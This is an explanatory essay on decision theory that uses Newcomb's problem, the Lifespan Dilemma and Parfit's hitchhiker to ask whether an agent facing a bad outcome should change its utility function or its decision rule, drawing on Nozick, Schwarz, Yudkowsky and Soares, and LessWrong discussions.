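# Newcomb's Problem and the Stability of an Agent's Utility Function

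## Newcomb's problem, utility functions and decision rules

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on what it should choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard about the puzzle at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend, and his essay set off a craze that the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". Philosophers have mostly used the problem to argue about rules for choosing, but it also raises a question about values, because a player who wants only money and reasons carefully about how to get it can predictably end up with very little.

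In Newcomb's problem, a player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. Before she arrived, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left it empty if it expected her to two-box. Its predictions have almost always been right. The player knows all this and also knows that nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain.

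| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's own version, and that he said the player had "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no percentage for its accuracy. Later writers made the small box transparent and gave the predictor's accuracy as a number so that they could do calculations, but neither change affects the structure of the problem.

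In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz asks what you should do in this situation, assuming that you want as much money as possible and have no other relevant desires. This assumption is easy to overlook, but it gives the player a utility function, and everything below depends on it.

### What a utility function is

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. In the theory of rational choice, the term now has a much broader meaning. Schwarz includes bodily cravings, moral commitments, a person's image of who she wants to be, and anything else that moves her to act. On this account, an agent could care only about money, though such an agent would be strange.

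For decisions under uncertainty, utilities must measure how far apart the outcomes are as well as rank them. These distances are usually found by asking about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays, in which you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's is 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative distances are not.

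These numbers might only summarise what someone chooses or would choose, a view that Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call "behaviourism". On the view they call "mentalism", the numbers describe real mental states, such as the judgment that one outcome is better than another, which explain her choices. Their main opponents, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices might be the best evidence of what someone values even if valuing does not consist in choosing. Most philosophers and decision theorists side with the mentalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,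 although behaviourism still has defenders, at least for empirical economics.

The difference matters in Newcomb's problem. A mentalist can say that a player who leaves the visible $1,000 on the table wants only money and pursues it in an unusual way. For a strict behaviourist, there may be no difference between "she wants money and follows rule A" and "she wants something else and follows rule B" if both fit all the same choices. Asking whether an agent should change its values *rather than* its rule assumes that the two are distinct, which is much easier to maintain on the mentalist reading.

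A decision rule takes an agent from its beliefs and values to a choice. Schwarz illustrates the difference between values and decision rules with a person in an abusive relationship whose partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him. She does things that hurt her, but they may serve that desire perfectly well. If something is wrong with her choices, the fault plausibly lies in what she wants rather than in how she pursues it. In Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually discuss it, by contrast, everyone agrees about what the player wants but not about how she should pursue it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, quote the philosopher James Joyce as saying that the rival theories share an account of valuing but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts.

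### The two standard calculations

Under all the rules in this dispute, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rules differ in which probabilities they use. In the calculations, one dollar is worth one unit of utility.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that, once taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. The player supposes that she has performed an act, works out how likely each outcome is on that supposition, and averages. Write *p* for the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act she supposes. Then her two options are worth:

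- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, which simplifies to 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

At *p* = 0.99, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. With the 90% predictor that Schmidtz and Wright use, the figures are $900,000 and $101,000. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.5005, so an EDT agent will take one box if the predictor is more than a twentieth of a percentage point better than a fair coin.

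The predictor's "accuracy" can mean two different things, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. "The predictor is right 90% of the time" most naturally means that 90% of the people it predicts will one-box do so. EDT uses the share of one-boxers whom the predictor had predicted would one-box, which can be quite different. Suppose there are 1,000 players. The predictor predicts that 100 will one-box, and 90 of them do. It predicts that the other 900 will two-box, and 810 of them do. It is right about 90% of each group, but it correctly predicted the choice of only 90 of the 180 people who one-boxed. A one-boxer in this example therefore has a 50% chance of getting the million, though she still does far better on average than a two-boxer. The standard problem avoids this complication by stipulating that *p* is the probability EDT uses.

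Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Here the player asks how likely the opaque box is to be full *if she were to* take one box, and how likely if she were to take both. Her act has no influence on a prediction already made, so both probabilities have the same value, *q*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed this way of calculating in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print six years later.

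- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q*
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is. Nobody has to know how good the predictor is.

Schwarz argues for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who helped to prepare them, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. If the opaque box is empty, she will signal "both", so that you at least get the thousand. If it is full, she will also signal "both". You already know what she will advise, so it would be odd to wait for her signal before acting on it. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and money was the only thing anyone wanted.

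The payoff table can be drawn in more than one way, so it does not settle the matter. In the table above, the bottom row pays more than the top row in both columns. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row is better in both columns. Choosing a row because it is better in every column is justified only if the columns are independent of the act. A student ignores this requirement if she reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would have had more fun without studying. Schwarz traces the whole dispute to what "independent" means. If it means that the act gives no evidence about which column one is in, the original table is unsuitable and EDT follows. If it means that the act has no causal influence on the column,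 the table is suitable and the player should take both boxes.

CDT's recommendation depends only on the order of the payoffs, while EDT's also depends on the distances between them. Under CDT, two-boxing wins as long as the agent prefers more money to less. Under EDT, if the four payoffs have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst and the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing averages 1.98 and two-boxing 1.02. Raising the best payoff's utility from 3 to 1,000 keeps the order the same but raises the average for two-boxing to 10.99, so an EDT agent should take both boxes. A player who places extreme value on the last $1,000 of $1,001,000 might therefore two-box under either rule, but a CDT agent will one-box only if the order of some of its outcomes is reversed.

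### Functional decision theory and the transparent boxes

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the rule that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An FDT agent takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other's answer stays the same. So when the player imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that there is a 99% chance the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. She calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but for a different reason: she considers only correlations that hold because something depends on her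 decision procedure, and ignores merely statistical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is an open problem how to tell, in general, what depends on a decision procedure.

EDT and FDT lead to the same act in the ordinary problem, but to different acts in a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. In this variant, both boxes are transparent, and the player sees that both are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

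A CDT agent takes both boxes, for the same reason as before. So does an EDT agent, because it can already see the million. Its choice is no longer evidence about whether the money is there, so it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes only the large box. It evaluates what its procedure does on seeing two full boxes, and takes into account that an agent with a different procedure might never have seen them. Suppose the agent would take both boxes if it found the large one empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that one-boxes on seeing two full boxes then earns $990,010 on average, and one that two-boxes earns $11,000.

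This result is hard to like, because the player can see that taking both boxes would make her $1,000 richer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think she should take both, and Schmidtz and Wright agree. In the original problem, Schmidtz and Wright would take only the opaque box if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction, but they would take both boxes if they could see inside.

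But EDT also has an awkward consequence here, because an agent who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid learning something true. In an exercise Schwarz sets, the predictor threatens to show the player what is in the opaque box unless she pays 100,000. An EDT agent pays because it foresees that it would take both boxes whatever it saw. With a 95% predictor, looking is therefore worth 51,000, while paying and then taking only the opaque box is worth 950,000 less the fee, or 850,000.

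The player's utility function is the same in all of these cases. She wants dollars, and the rules leave her with very different amounts. Causal decision theorists deny that a two-boxer's smaller winnings show any mistake, and whether they are right is disputed. Still, a CDT agent who knows she will face the predictor next week can expect to get only $1,000, and by her own standards she would rather have the million. She could adopt a different rule before the predictor makes its forecast. She could also keep the rule and change what she wants. If she came to loathe the visible $1,000 enough to prefer $1,000,000 without it to $1,001,000 with it, and nothing to $1,000, she would take one box under CDT, and a good predictor would fill it. Decision theorists have mostly considered only new rules, on the principle that the utility function is "not up for grabs". This leaves the question of which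 an agent may change when its values and its decision rule together lead to a poor result.

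## What it means to say the utility function is not up for grabs

"The utility function is not up for grabs" is a saying on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, whose wiki had a page on it by October 2009. When an agent's values lead somewhere terrible, adopting slightly different values can look easier than finding a mistake in the reasoning, and people use the saying to warn against this. The temptation is especially strong in a thought experiment called the Lifespan Dilemma, and one of the clearest uses of the saying comes from a discussion of it.

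### The Lifespan Dilemma

In Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), you start with a 20% chance of dying within an hour and an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros. A salesman represents Omega, a hypothetical being that never lies and can do whatever it promises. He offers to extend your lifespan from L years to 10^L years if you pay one penny and accept a reduction of one part in a million in your chance of survival, to 79.99992%. He then repeats the offer again and again without charging the penny.

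These lifespans are easier to write in a more compact notation, where 10^^3 means a tower of three tens, 10^(10^10). You start at 10^^3, and each offer adds another ten to the tower.

| Offers accepted | Chance of surviving the hour | Lifespan in years if you survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10^^3 |
| 1 | 79.99992% | 10^^4 |
| 1 million | about 29% | 10^^1,000,003 |
| about 2.3 billion | 1 in 10^1000 | 10^^2,302,360,800 |

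By the last row you face almost certain death. For another penny, the salesman will give you back the gamble you started with. If you agree, you will have paid two cents to end up where you began, although you liked every trade when you made it.

To see why each trade looks good, give death within the hour a utility of 0. Ignoring the penny, a trade raises your expected utility if the longer life is worth more than the shorter one by just over one part in a million. Even if the value of a life grows only with the logarithm of its length, the first trade easily meets this condition, because it raises that value from 10 billion to 10^(10 billion).

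Yudkowsky based the dilemma on an argument by Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor. Dai pointed out that if the value of a longer life has no upper limit, an agent should give up an 80% chance of a very long life for a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky's chain of small trades makes this conclusion harder to reject, because anyone who refuses the final gamble has to refuse at least one of the trades leading to it.

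One commenter suggested making the value of life grow so slowly that the trades stop being attractive. The utility function would follow the logarithm of lifespan at first, then the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on. In an extreme case, where a life is worth only the number of tens in its tower, you would stop after about a million offers, with a 29% chance of survival, unless Omega promised lifespans that grow faster than towers of tens. Dai replied to a similar proposal that his argument works against any utility function without an upper limit.

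An upper limit on utility blocks the argument. If the original lifespan is worth 90% of the best possible life, then an 80% chance of it is worth 72% of the maximum, and no promised lifespan, however long, can compensate for a survival chance below 72%. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that avoiding the final gamble seems to require either a bounded utility function or giving up expected utility maximisation.

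One commenter tried giving up expected utility maximisation by ignoring the best 5% of outcomes and averaging the rest. A 1 in 10^1000 chance of a long life then counts for nothing, however long the life. The commenter also noticed that someone following this rule with $100 would accept a 10% chance of multiplying it by 100, and if she won, she would accept the same bet again. Together, the bets give her a 1% chance of $1 million, which she would have refused if offered it directly. To fix this inconsistency, the commenter applied the rule to whole plans instead of single choices.

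### How the saying entered the discussion

Most people would probably find a bounded utility function the more comfortable way out of the dilemma. When someone asked what was wrong with it, a commenter called pengvado replied that there is nothing wrong with having one, but "the utility function isn't up for grabs". A person who cares about something without limit can't solve the dilemma by switching to a bounded function, because she would then be optimising for something other than what she wanted.

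Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had coined the phrase and asked what it meant. Yudkowsky apparently also believed that moral arguments can and should persuade people. If arguments can change what we value, in what sense is our utility function not up for grabs?

On the discussion page, LessWrong's *Talk:The utility function is not up for grabs* (2009), Zack M. Davis, who created the wiki page, grouped the saying with the idea that rationalists should win, which partly explains what it means. That idea appears in Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where winning means getting whatever one's utility function values, including other people's happiness or events a million years away. On this view, the theory of rational choice exists to help an agent win, and the agent's values determine what counts as winning.

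The saying that the utility function is not up for grabs can be a point about how decision problems work or about what rationality can criticise. It can also mean that an agent should not change its values, which is a much stronger claim.

### Values as part of the problem

In January 2012, a user called DanielLC objected on the discussion page that the saying was backwards. DanielLC argued that once you have prior probabilities (your probabilities before seeing some evidence), the evidence dictates your posterior probabilities, but you can have your own utility function, so the utility function *is* up for grabs. Vladimir Nesov, who also edited the wiki page, replied the next day that a utility function, like a prior, is part of the problem statement and not something you can change.

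Nesov's point is easiest to see in a textbook problem. If the problem specifies that the player in front of the two boxes wants only money, we can't solve it by having her despise the visible $1,000, because that would be a different problem. Similarly, if the Lifespan Dilemma specifies an agent who values longer life without limit, "I would value it only up to a point" is not advice for that agent. On this reading of the saying, the agent must either take the trades or find a better decision rule.

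This seems right, but it is a point about keeping the terms of a problem fixed while solving it. It doesn't imply that the agent in the problem must keep its values fixed. The comparison with priors suggests the opposite, because an agent starts with a prior and replaces it when it learns something. Evidence doesn't act on values in the same way, so the comparison is limited, but it does show that something specified in the problem statement can change during the events the problem describes.

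DanielLC's remark could mean two things. If it means that nobody can tell you which utility function to have, Davis and Nesov would agree, because their wiki page makes nearly the same point. An agent that happens to have bounded values can then turn down the salesman without having to justify those values. If DanielLC instead meant that an agent can *pick* its utility function, then an agent with unbounded values could pick a bounded one when the salesman arrives. But it would have to judge that choice by the unbounded values it still has, so being free to switch doesn't give it a reason to.

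### What rationality can criticise

The wiki page *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* makes a broader claim than Nesov's reply. In it, Nesov and Davis write that "Rationality in and of itself cannot constrain what you want", with exceptions for inconsistent wants and for mistakes about what you want.

The essay *On expected utility, part 2* makes a similar claim about choosing between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Expected utility maximisation requires consistency across such choices, but it doesn't determine whether the larger rescue is worth the risk. Someone who values each life equally will gamble, since the gamble saves ten people on average. Someone with different values might not, and the theory alone doesn't show that she is wrong.

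This principle permits very different responses to the Lifespan Dilemma. One commenter found the final gamble perfectly reasonable. Another would have stopped at a survival chance of about 79%, and when someone objected that this limit was arbitrary, the reply was that everyone's preferences are arbitrary. If rationality can't constrain what we want, neither commenter has made a mistake, as long as their other choices are consistent with their preferences.

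The exception for inconsistency does apply to the person who accepts every trade and then pays to return to the start. She prefers each gamble to the one before it and the first gamble to the last, so her preferences form a circle. No assignment of numbers can represent them, because the first gamble's number would have to be lower than itself. Telling her that her utility function is not up for grabs doesn't help, because she doesn't have one. She has to give up at least one preference, and consistency doesn't determine which. She could refuse a trade near the beginning or keep the last gamble instead of paying to go back.

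### Correcting a description of one's values

Davis's first version of the page made an exception only for wants that were logically contradictory. Nesov added the exception for mistakes, explaining in an edit note that beliefs about goals can be inaccurate even when they make sense in themselves. The edit matters because it allows someone to reject a utility function she had sincerely claimed as her own.

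Suppose a woman believes that she values extra years of life without limit. She follows the salesman to the last row of the table and is horrified. He tells her that she has learned something about her preferences. If he is right, she never valued life without limit, and a bounded utility function describes what she wanted all along. Adopting it would correct her description of her values without changing them.

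Now suppose she really does value life without limit, and she takes a drug to stop herself caring about anything beyond the first 10^^3 years. She might end up with the same bounded utility function, but this time her values have changed. Pengvado's objection applies to the drug but not to the correction, since pengvado didn't object to people whose utility functions are in fact bounded.

This also suggests how Yudkowsky could treat values as fixed and still believe in moral argument. One commenter pointed out that reasoning about the set of prime numbers doesn't change it, but can teach us things about it, such as whether it is finite. Moral arguments might teach us about our values in the same way. The person who had raised the puzzle found this a reasonable interpretation of the saying but doubted that it was true. This view assumes that each of us has a utility function that we can discover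 but can't change by reasoning.

If someone had never thought about astronomical lifespans before she met the salesman, her earlier choices might fit a bounded utility function and an unbounded one equally well. A strict behaviourist, who takes utility functions to be summaries of choices, would have no basis for saying which one she had. A mentalist can say that there was a fact about her values, but her attitudes may still have been too vague to settle which function she had. In that case, it is hard to say whether she is correcting her description of her values or making up her mind for the first time.

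If there is a fact, how much does her horror reveal about it? People do misdescribe what they value, often by making it too simple. *Fake Utility Functions* is about people who think they have found one moral principle from which all their other values follow. "More life is always better, without limit" could easily be such a principle. On the other hand, our feelings respond poorly to large numbers. One commenter felt about as little difference between the offered lifespans as between a billion dollars and a billion and one dollars. This could show that extra years stop mattering to the commenter, or only that nobody can imagine them.

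Another commenter tried to settle this with numbers that people can grasp. The commenter would take one ordinary lifespan for certain over a gamble with a 50% chance of ten lifespans and a 50% chance of immediate death, and wouldn't want to become someone who preferred the gamble. This looks like a real preference and not a failure of imagination. But it shows only that ten lifespans are worth less than twice as much as one to the commenter, and many unbounded utility functions have that property too.

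Bounded utility functions also have implications that are hard to accept. Suppose Omega offers to raise your lifespan from 10^^3 years to 10^^4 for a penny, without reducing your 80% chance of survival. If your utility for both lifespans is close enough to its upper limit, you should keep the penny. A commenter in the same thread called this absurd as well. If an unacceptable implication is evidence that we have misdescribed our values, this one counts against the bounded description, just as the final gamble counts against the unbounded one.

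The same commenter accepted that you have grounds for changing your preferences when they lead to a conclusion you find absurd. But unless the preferences are circular, such a conclusion usually depends on the decision rule as well. The woman's horror at the final gamble might be a reason to doubt expected utility maximisation rather than her account of what she wants. Yudkowsky thought that several similar puzzles had obvious answers, but he admitted that this one confused him.

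### Whether an agent should keep its values

Nothing so far shows that an agent should never change its values. Even if we take an agent's utility function as given and agree that it is not irrational, replacing it may be the best thing the agent can do *by that utility function*. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss such a change in an artificial general intelligence, but an example could use any kind of agent.

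Suppose we change the Lifespan Dilemma so that Omega never runs out of offers, and you receive none of your promised years until you turn down an offer. If you value life without limit, each new offer is better than stopping. But if you accept every offer, you never receive any years. A commenter noticed that you eventually have to refuse an offer to gain anything, even though you want to accept each one.

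An agent that evaluates the offers one at a time would do better here if it had a bounded utility function. If its new values led it to stop after a million offers, it would have a 29% chance of living for 10^^1,000,003 years, which is far better than nothing by its original, unbounded values. The change would therefore get the agent more of what it originally wanted, even though Pengvado was right that it would afterwards be optimising for something else.

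The example has limits, because the agent could instead keep its values and resolve to stop after a million offers, if it could stick to that. No stopping point is best, since accepting one more offer would always have been better. And if Omega planned to make only 2.3 billion offers, an agent that maximises expected utility with unbounded, fast-growing values would do best by accepting all of them, so putting an upper limit on those values would make things worse by its own standards. Whether the change is a good idea depends on the situation, as we should expect if no general rule forbids it.

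A more ordinary reason for an agent to keep its values is that a future self who shares them will usually serve them better. This makes pengvado's advice sensible in most cases, but the benefit of changing values can outweigh the benefit of keeping them.

Our future selves may also know more than we do. In another exchange under the dilemma, Dai asked a commenter to imagine being copied and to consider whether the copies should cooperate. The commenter had a preference but was reluctant to impose it on the copies, comparing this to being bound by a nine-year-old's views about cooties. Dai replied that the copies would want something different because of a quirk in how humans make decisions, not because they had learned anything. If Dai is right, the copies' disagreement gives the original person no reason to think she has misdescribed her values. She might still decide to let them differ,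 perhaps because she values their freedom to choose.

Some agents might also want to keep their values for the sake of keeping them. Such an agent would lose something it wants by changing, even if the change brought it more money or more years of life. But if rationality can't require an agent to want any particular thing, it can't require every agent to want this.

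## Explaining a choice by different values or by a different decision rule

Whether an agent should change its values or its decision rule is a clear question only if we can tell which of the two explains its choices. Suppose a player takes only the opaque box, leaving the visible $1,000. She may want nothing but money and follow EDT or FDT, or she may follow CDT and want something besides money, such as being a one-boxer. The second explanation is an example of redescription, which means adding features to the outcomes and giving them utility.

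To work out how strong the extra desire would have to be, suppose taking one box is worth a bonus of *b* dollars to her, whatever the boxes contain. As before, *q* is her probability that the opaque box is full, which under CDT does not depend on her choice.

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q* + *b*
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

The first terms are the same, so she takes one box exactly when *b* is more than $1,000. A good predictor will foresee this and fill the opaque box, but the million plays no part in her reasoning. She would leave the $1,000 behind even if she knew the opaque box was empty.

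Redescribing an agent's values can also turn a one-boxer into a two-boxer. *Two-boxing is irrational* mentions a player who wishes to take all the money there is, as an end in itself. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more to an EDT agent than two-boxing, so she would two-box only if she valued taking all the money, for its own sake, at more than that. The paper sets such players aside on the grounds that the problem is interesting only if money is the player's sole aim.

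The main argument of *Two-boxing is irrational* is about what a player could be aiming at once she has decided to take both boxes. She expects to get $1,000. Wanting more than nothing can't justify her choice, because she still believes that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box. Her only remaining aim is to get more than she *would* get by one-boxing. According to the paper, such an aim can justify an act only if it leads to a goal that we can state without the "would". For example, a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made, and who puts that figure at $1 million, acquires the goal of making more than $1 million. The two-boxer acquires no such goal, so the paper concludes that two-boxing is irrational.

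A causal decision theorist can reply that the two-boxer wants only money, and that comparing what she would get from each act is her way of pursuing it, not something else she wants. If so, the paper misclassifies part of her decision rule as one of her values.

### Symbolic utility

So far *b* is only a number, with no explanation of why anyone would value one-boxing for its own sake. *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick 1991) offers an account of how an act can acquire this sort of value, which Nozick included in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). An act can stand for something else, and a person may then treat the act as though it had some of the value of what it stands for, which Nozick called symbolic utility.

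One of Nozick's examples is compulsive hand-washing, which may symbolise removing guilt. People also once risked death in duels to maintain their honour, and Nozick suspected that some anti-drug measures survive because they symbolise reducing drug use. If someone keeps doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect she claims, that is a sign that its symbolic value matters to her. Nozick didn't think symbolic utility was always a mistake. Treating other people with respect can symbolise being a caring or unselfish person, and he counted this among our reasons for acting ethically.

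A one-boxer might see leaving the $1,000 behind as what a trustworthy person would do, even if she doesn't believe it will make her trustworthy. If she values what the act stands for at more than $1,000, she will take one box under CDT.

But Nozick advised against adding symbolic utility to an act's other utilities. One reason is that it may not scale with probability, since a one-tenth chance of reaching a goal may not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, or may not symbolise the goal at all. People may also think it right to give symbols more weight in some kinds of choice than in others. Nozick therefore described symbolic utility as a different kind of connection to ordinary utility, alongside causal and evidential connections, and gave it a separate weight in his decision rule. This makes his account hard to classify, because the player's values determine what one-boxing stands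 for and how much she cares about that, while her decision rule determines how much symbols should count in her decision.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

If values and rules can each account for a one-boxer, perhaps no observation could favour one explanation over the other. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay by the LessWrong contributor SilasBarta, makes this claim about a related case. It uses a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are lost in the desert and close to death. Omega, which here predicts your behaviour perfectly, will rescue you only if it expects you to give it one cent from your bank account after you recover. You never speak to Omega, so you make no promise. Once you wake up in safety, paying can't do you any further good, but Omega would not have rescued you if you were going to keep the cent.

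SilasBarta explains in two ways why a survivor might pay. The survivor may value Omega's gains as well as his own, and prefer Omega having the cent to keeping it himself. Or he may care only about himself, but have one of the decision rules that get people out of the desert. SilasBarta calls these explanations "observationally equivalent" and prefers the second, because it doesn't require us to believe that the survivor cares about Omega for its own sake.

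The essay extends this reasoning to parents, with natural selection taking Omega's role. Genes that produce neglectful parents die out, so a purely selfish parent with a decision rule that survived selection would look after her children just as a loving parent does. SilasBarta adds that the point isn't to promote a cynical view of parents.

One commenter preferred to explain everything by values, arguing that natural selection adjusted what we want and left us with a standard decision rule, or something close to it. In the commenter's example, a traveller promises to pay a driver for rescuing him. The driver, an imperfect predictor, reads the traveller's body language and believes him. The traveller then pays because breaking his promise would be worse for him than losing the money. The commenter also thought it obvious that parents have their children's welfare in their utility functions.

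SilasBarta's appeal to simplicity doesn't settle whether the survivor pays because of different values or a different decision rule. SilasBarta claims that both explanations have to assume a restriction on the survivor's decision rule, so the explanation by rule needs no extra assumption. But Omega rescues anyone who will pay, for whatever reason, including a CDT agent who places enough value on Omega's getting the cent. We can explain the payment by an unusual desire and an ordinary rule, or by an ordinary desire and an unusual rule, and it isn't clear which is simpler.

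The two explanations also lead to different predictions beyond the single payment. When the survivor pays, he loses a cent and Omega gains one. If a cent is worth the same to each of them and he cares about them equally, he will be indifferent. To pay because of his values, he has to care *more* about Omega's cent than about his own. He should then be willing to give Omega a cent at other times too, for instance if Omega had rescued him without expecting anything. A selfish survivor who pays only because of his decision rule would keep his money in that case. If the commenter's traveller pays only because he dislikes breaking promises, he won't pay in SilasBarta's version, where he made no promise.

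We could still explain the survivor's behaviour in this test by his values if we suppose that he values Omega's gain only when his rescue depended on the payment. That fits all the behaviour, but the new desire includes the same condition that the decision rule was supposed to explain.

### A test that separates values from decision rules

Newcomb's problem separates the two explanations better than many cases of cooperation do, because ordinary human concerns have less influence on it. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a prisoner and her clone who must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses, since this shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. If she cares about the clone's sentence as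 much as her own, she should compare the total years instead. Confessing gives a total of ten years whatever the clone does, while silence gives two if the clone is also silent and ten if the clone confesses, so silence is never worse and may be much better.

Schwarz would therefore build a successful agent by giving it CDT and concern for others, rather than FDT. But he notes that this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nobody else needs the visible $1,000, so concern for others gives the agent no reason to leave it behind. A CDT agent who leaves it must have a more unusual desire than concern for others.

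We can look for such a desire by varying the visible sum, *r*, and the predictor's accuracy, *p*. If we replace the $1,000 in the earlier calculation with *r*, an EDT agent who wants only money takes one box as long as *r* is less than 1,000,000(2*p* − 1). At *p* = 0.99 this limit is $980,000, a figure Nozick also gives. By our own derivation, a CDT agent with a bonus of value *b* switches to two-boxing when *r* exceeds *b*.

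If the bonus happens to be worth $980,000, raising the visible sum won't distinguish the bonus agent from the EDT agent, but lowering the predictor's accuracy will. At *p* = 0.5 the predictor is no better than chance, and the most the EDT agent will give up by leaving the visible sum falls to zero, so she takes both boxes. The bonus agent still takes one, because her calculation doesn't use *p*.

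An FDT agent behaves like the EDT agent in both of these tests, but the two behave differently in Drescher's variant, where both boxes are transparent. The table adds the case where the player sees that the large box is empty. The bonus agent's bonus is $5,000. Unless the column gives a different value, the predictor is 99% accurate and the visible sum is $1,000.

| | Ordinary problem | $10,000 visible | 50% accurate predictor | Sees both boxes full | Sees large box empty |
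|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, wants only money | both | both | both | both | both |
| EDT, wants only money | one | one | both | both | both |
| FDT, wants only money | one | one | both | one | both |
| CDT with a $5,000 bonus | one | both | one | one | one |

The bonus agent behaves strangely in the last column. She sees an empty box and a box with $1,000 in it, and takes only the empty one. The FDT agent takes the $1,000, because this predictor forecasts only what an agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

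In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports trying part of this test on an undergraduate class. Many of the students who took one box agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes were transparent. He concluded that few of his one-boxers were following EDT. The students argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was there, which sounds more like FDT than a fondness for one-boxing. Asking them about a large box they could see was empty would have helped rule out such a fondness.

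### Weights and doubts

Nozick varied the visible sum for a different purpose. He thought that few people would take both boxes if the visible sum were only $1, even if they had two-boxed in the original problem. He also thought that few one-boxers would be comfortable leaving $900,000 on the table. He took this to show that nobody has complete confidence in either CDT or EDT, and proposed that an agent should choose the act with the highest "decision-value":

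Decision-value = *W*c × causal expected utility + *W*e × evidential expected utility

The *W*s are the weights the agent gives to the two rules, and symbolic utility can be added as a third term. Nozick thought both rules capture legitimate reasons, and he didn't regard the weights as merely measuring uncertainty about which rule is correct. He also argued that supporters of CDT and EDT might disagree about the weights, rather than about facts or values.

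If the two weights add up to 1, an agent who maximises decision-value takes one box as long as *r* is less than *W*e × 1,000,000(2*p* − 1). With equal weights and a 99% accurate predictor, the limit is $490,000. In the original problem, she takes one box if the weight she gives EDT is more than about one in a thousand. A committed two-boxer who would take one box if the other held only $1 must therefore give EDT a weight between about one in a million and one in a thousand. Nozick's explanation of these people is less natural than it first appears, because it requires their weights to fall within this narrow range.

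His observations are also impressions of how people would choose, not experimental results, and they have other explanations. A CDT agent with a fixed bonus of $50,000 for taking one box would also leave $1,000 behind but take $900,000. So would many people who doubt the terms of the problem. Schmidtz and Wright think that some people take one box because they find it hard to believe that their choice has no influence on the prediction. Such a doubt could lead even a CDT agent who wants only money to take one box. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *s* that her choice influences the prediction. She then takes one box as long as *r* is less than *s* × 1,000,000(2*p* − 1), which is Nozick's limit with the probability *s* in place of a weight. If she thinks there is even a 0.2% chance that she can influence the prediction, she will leave the $1,000 behind.

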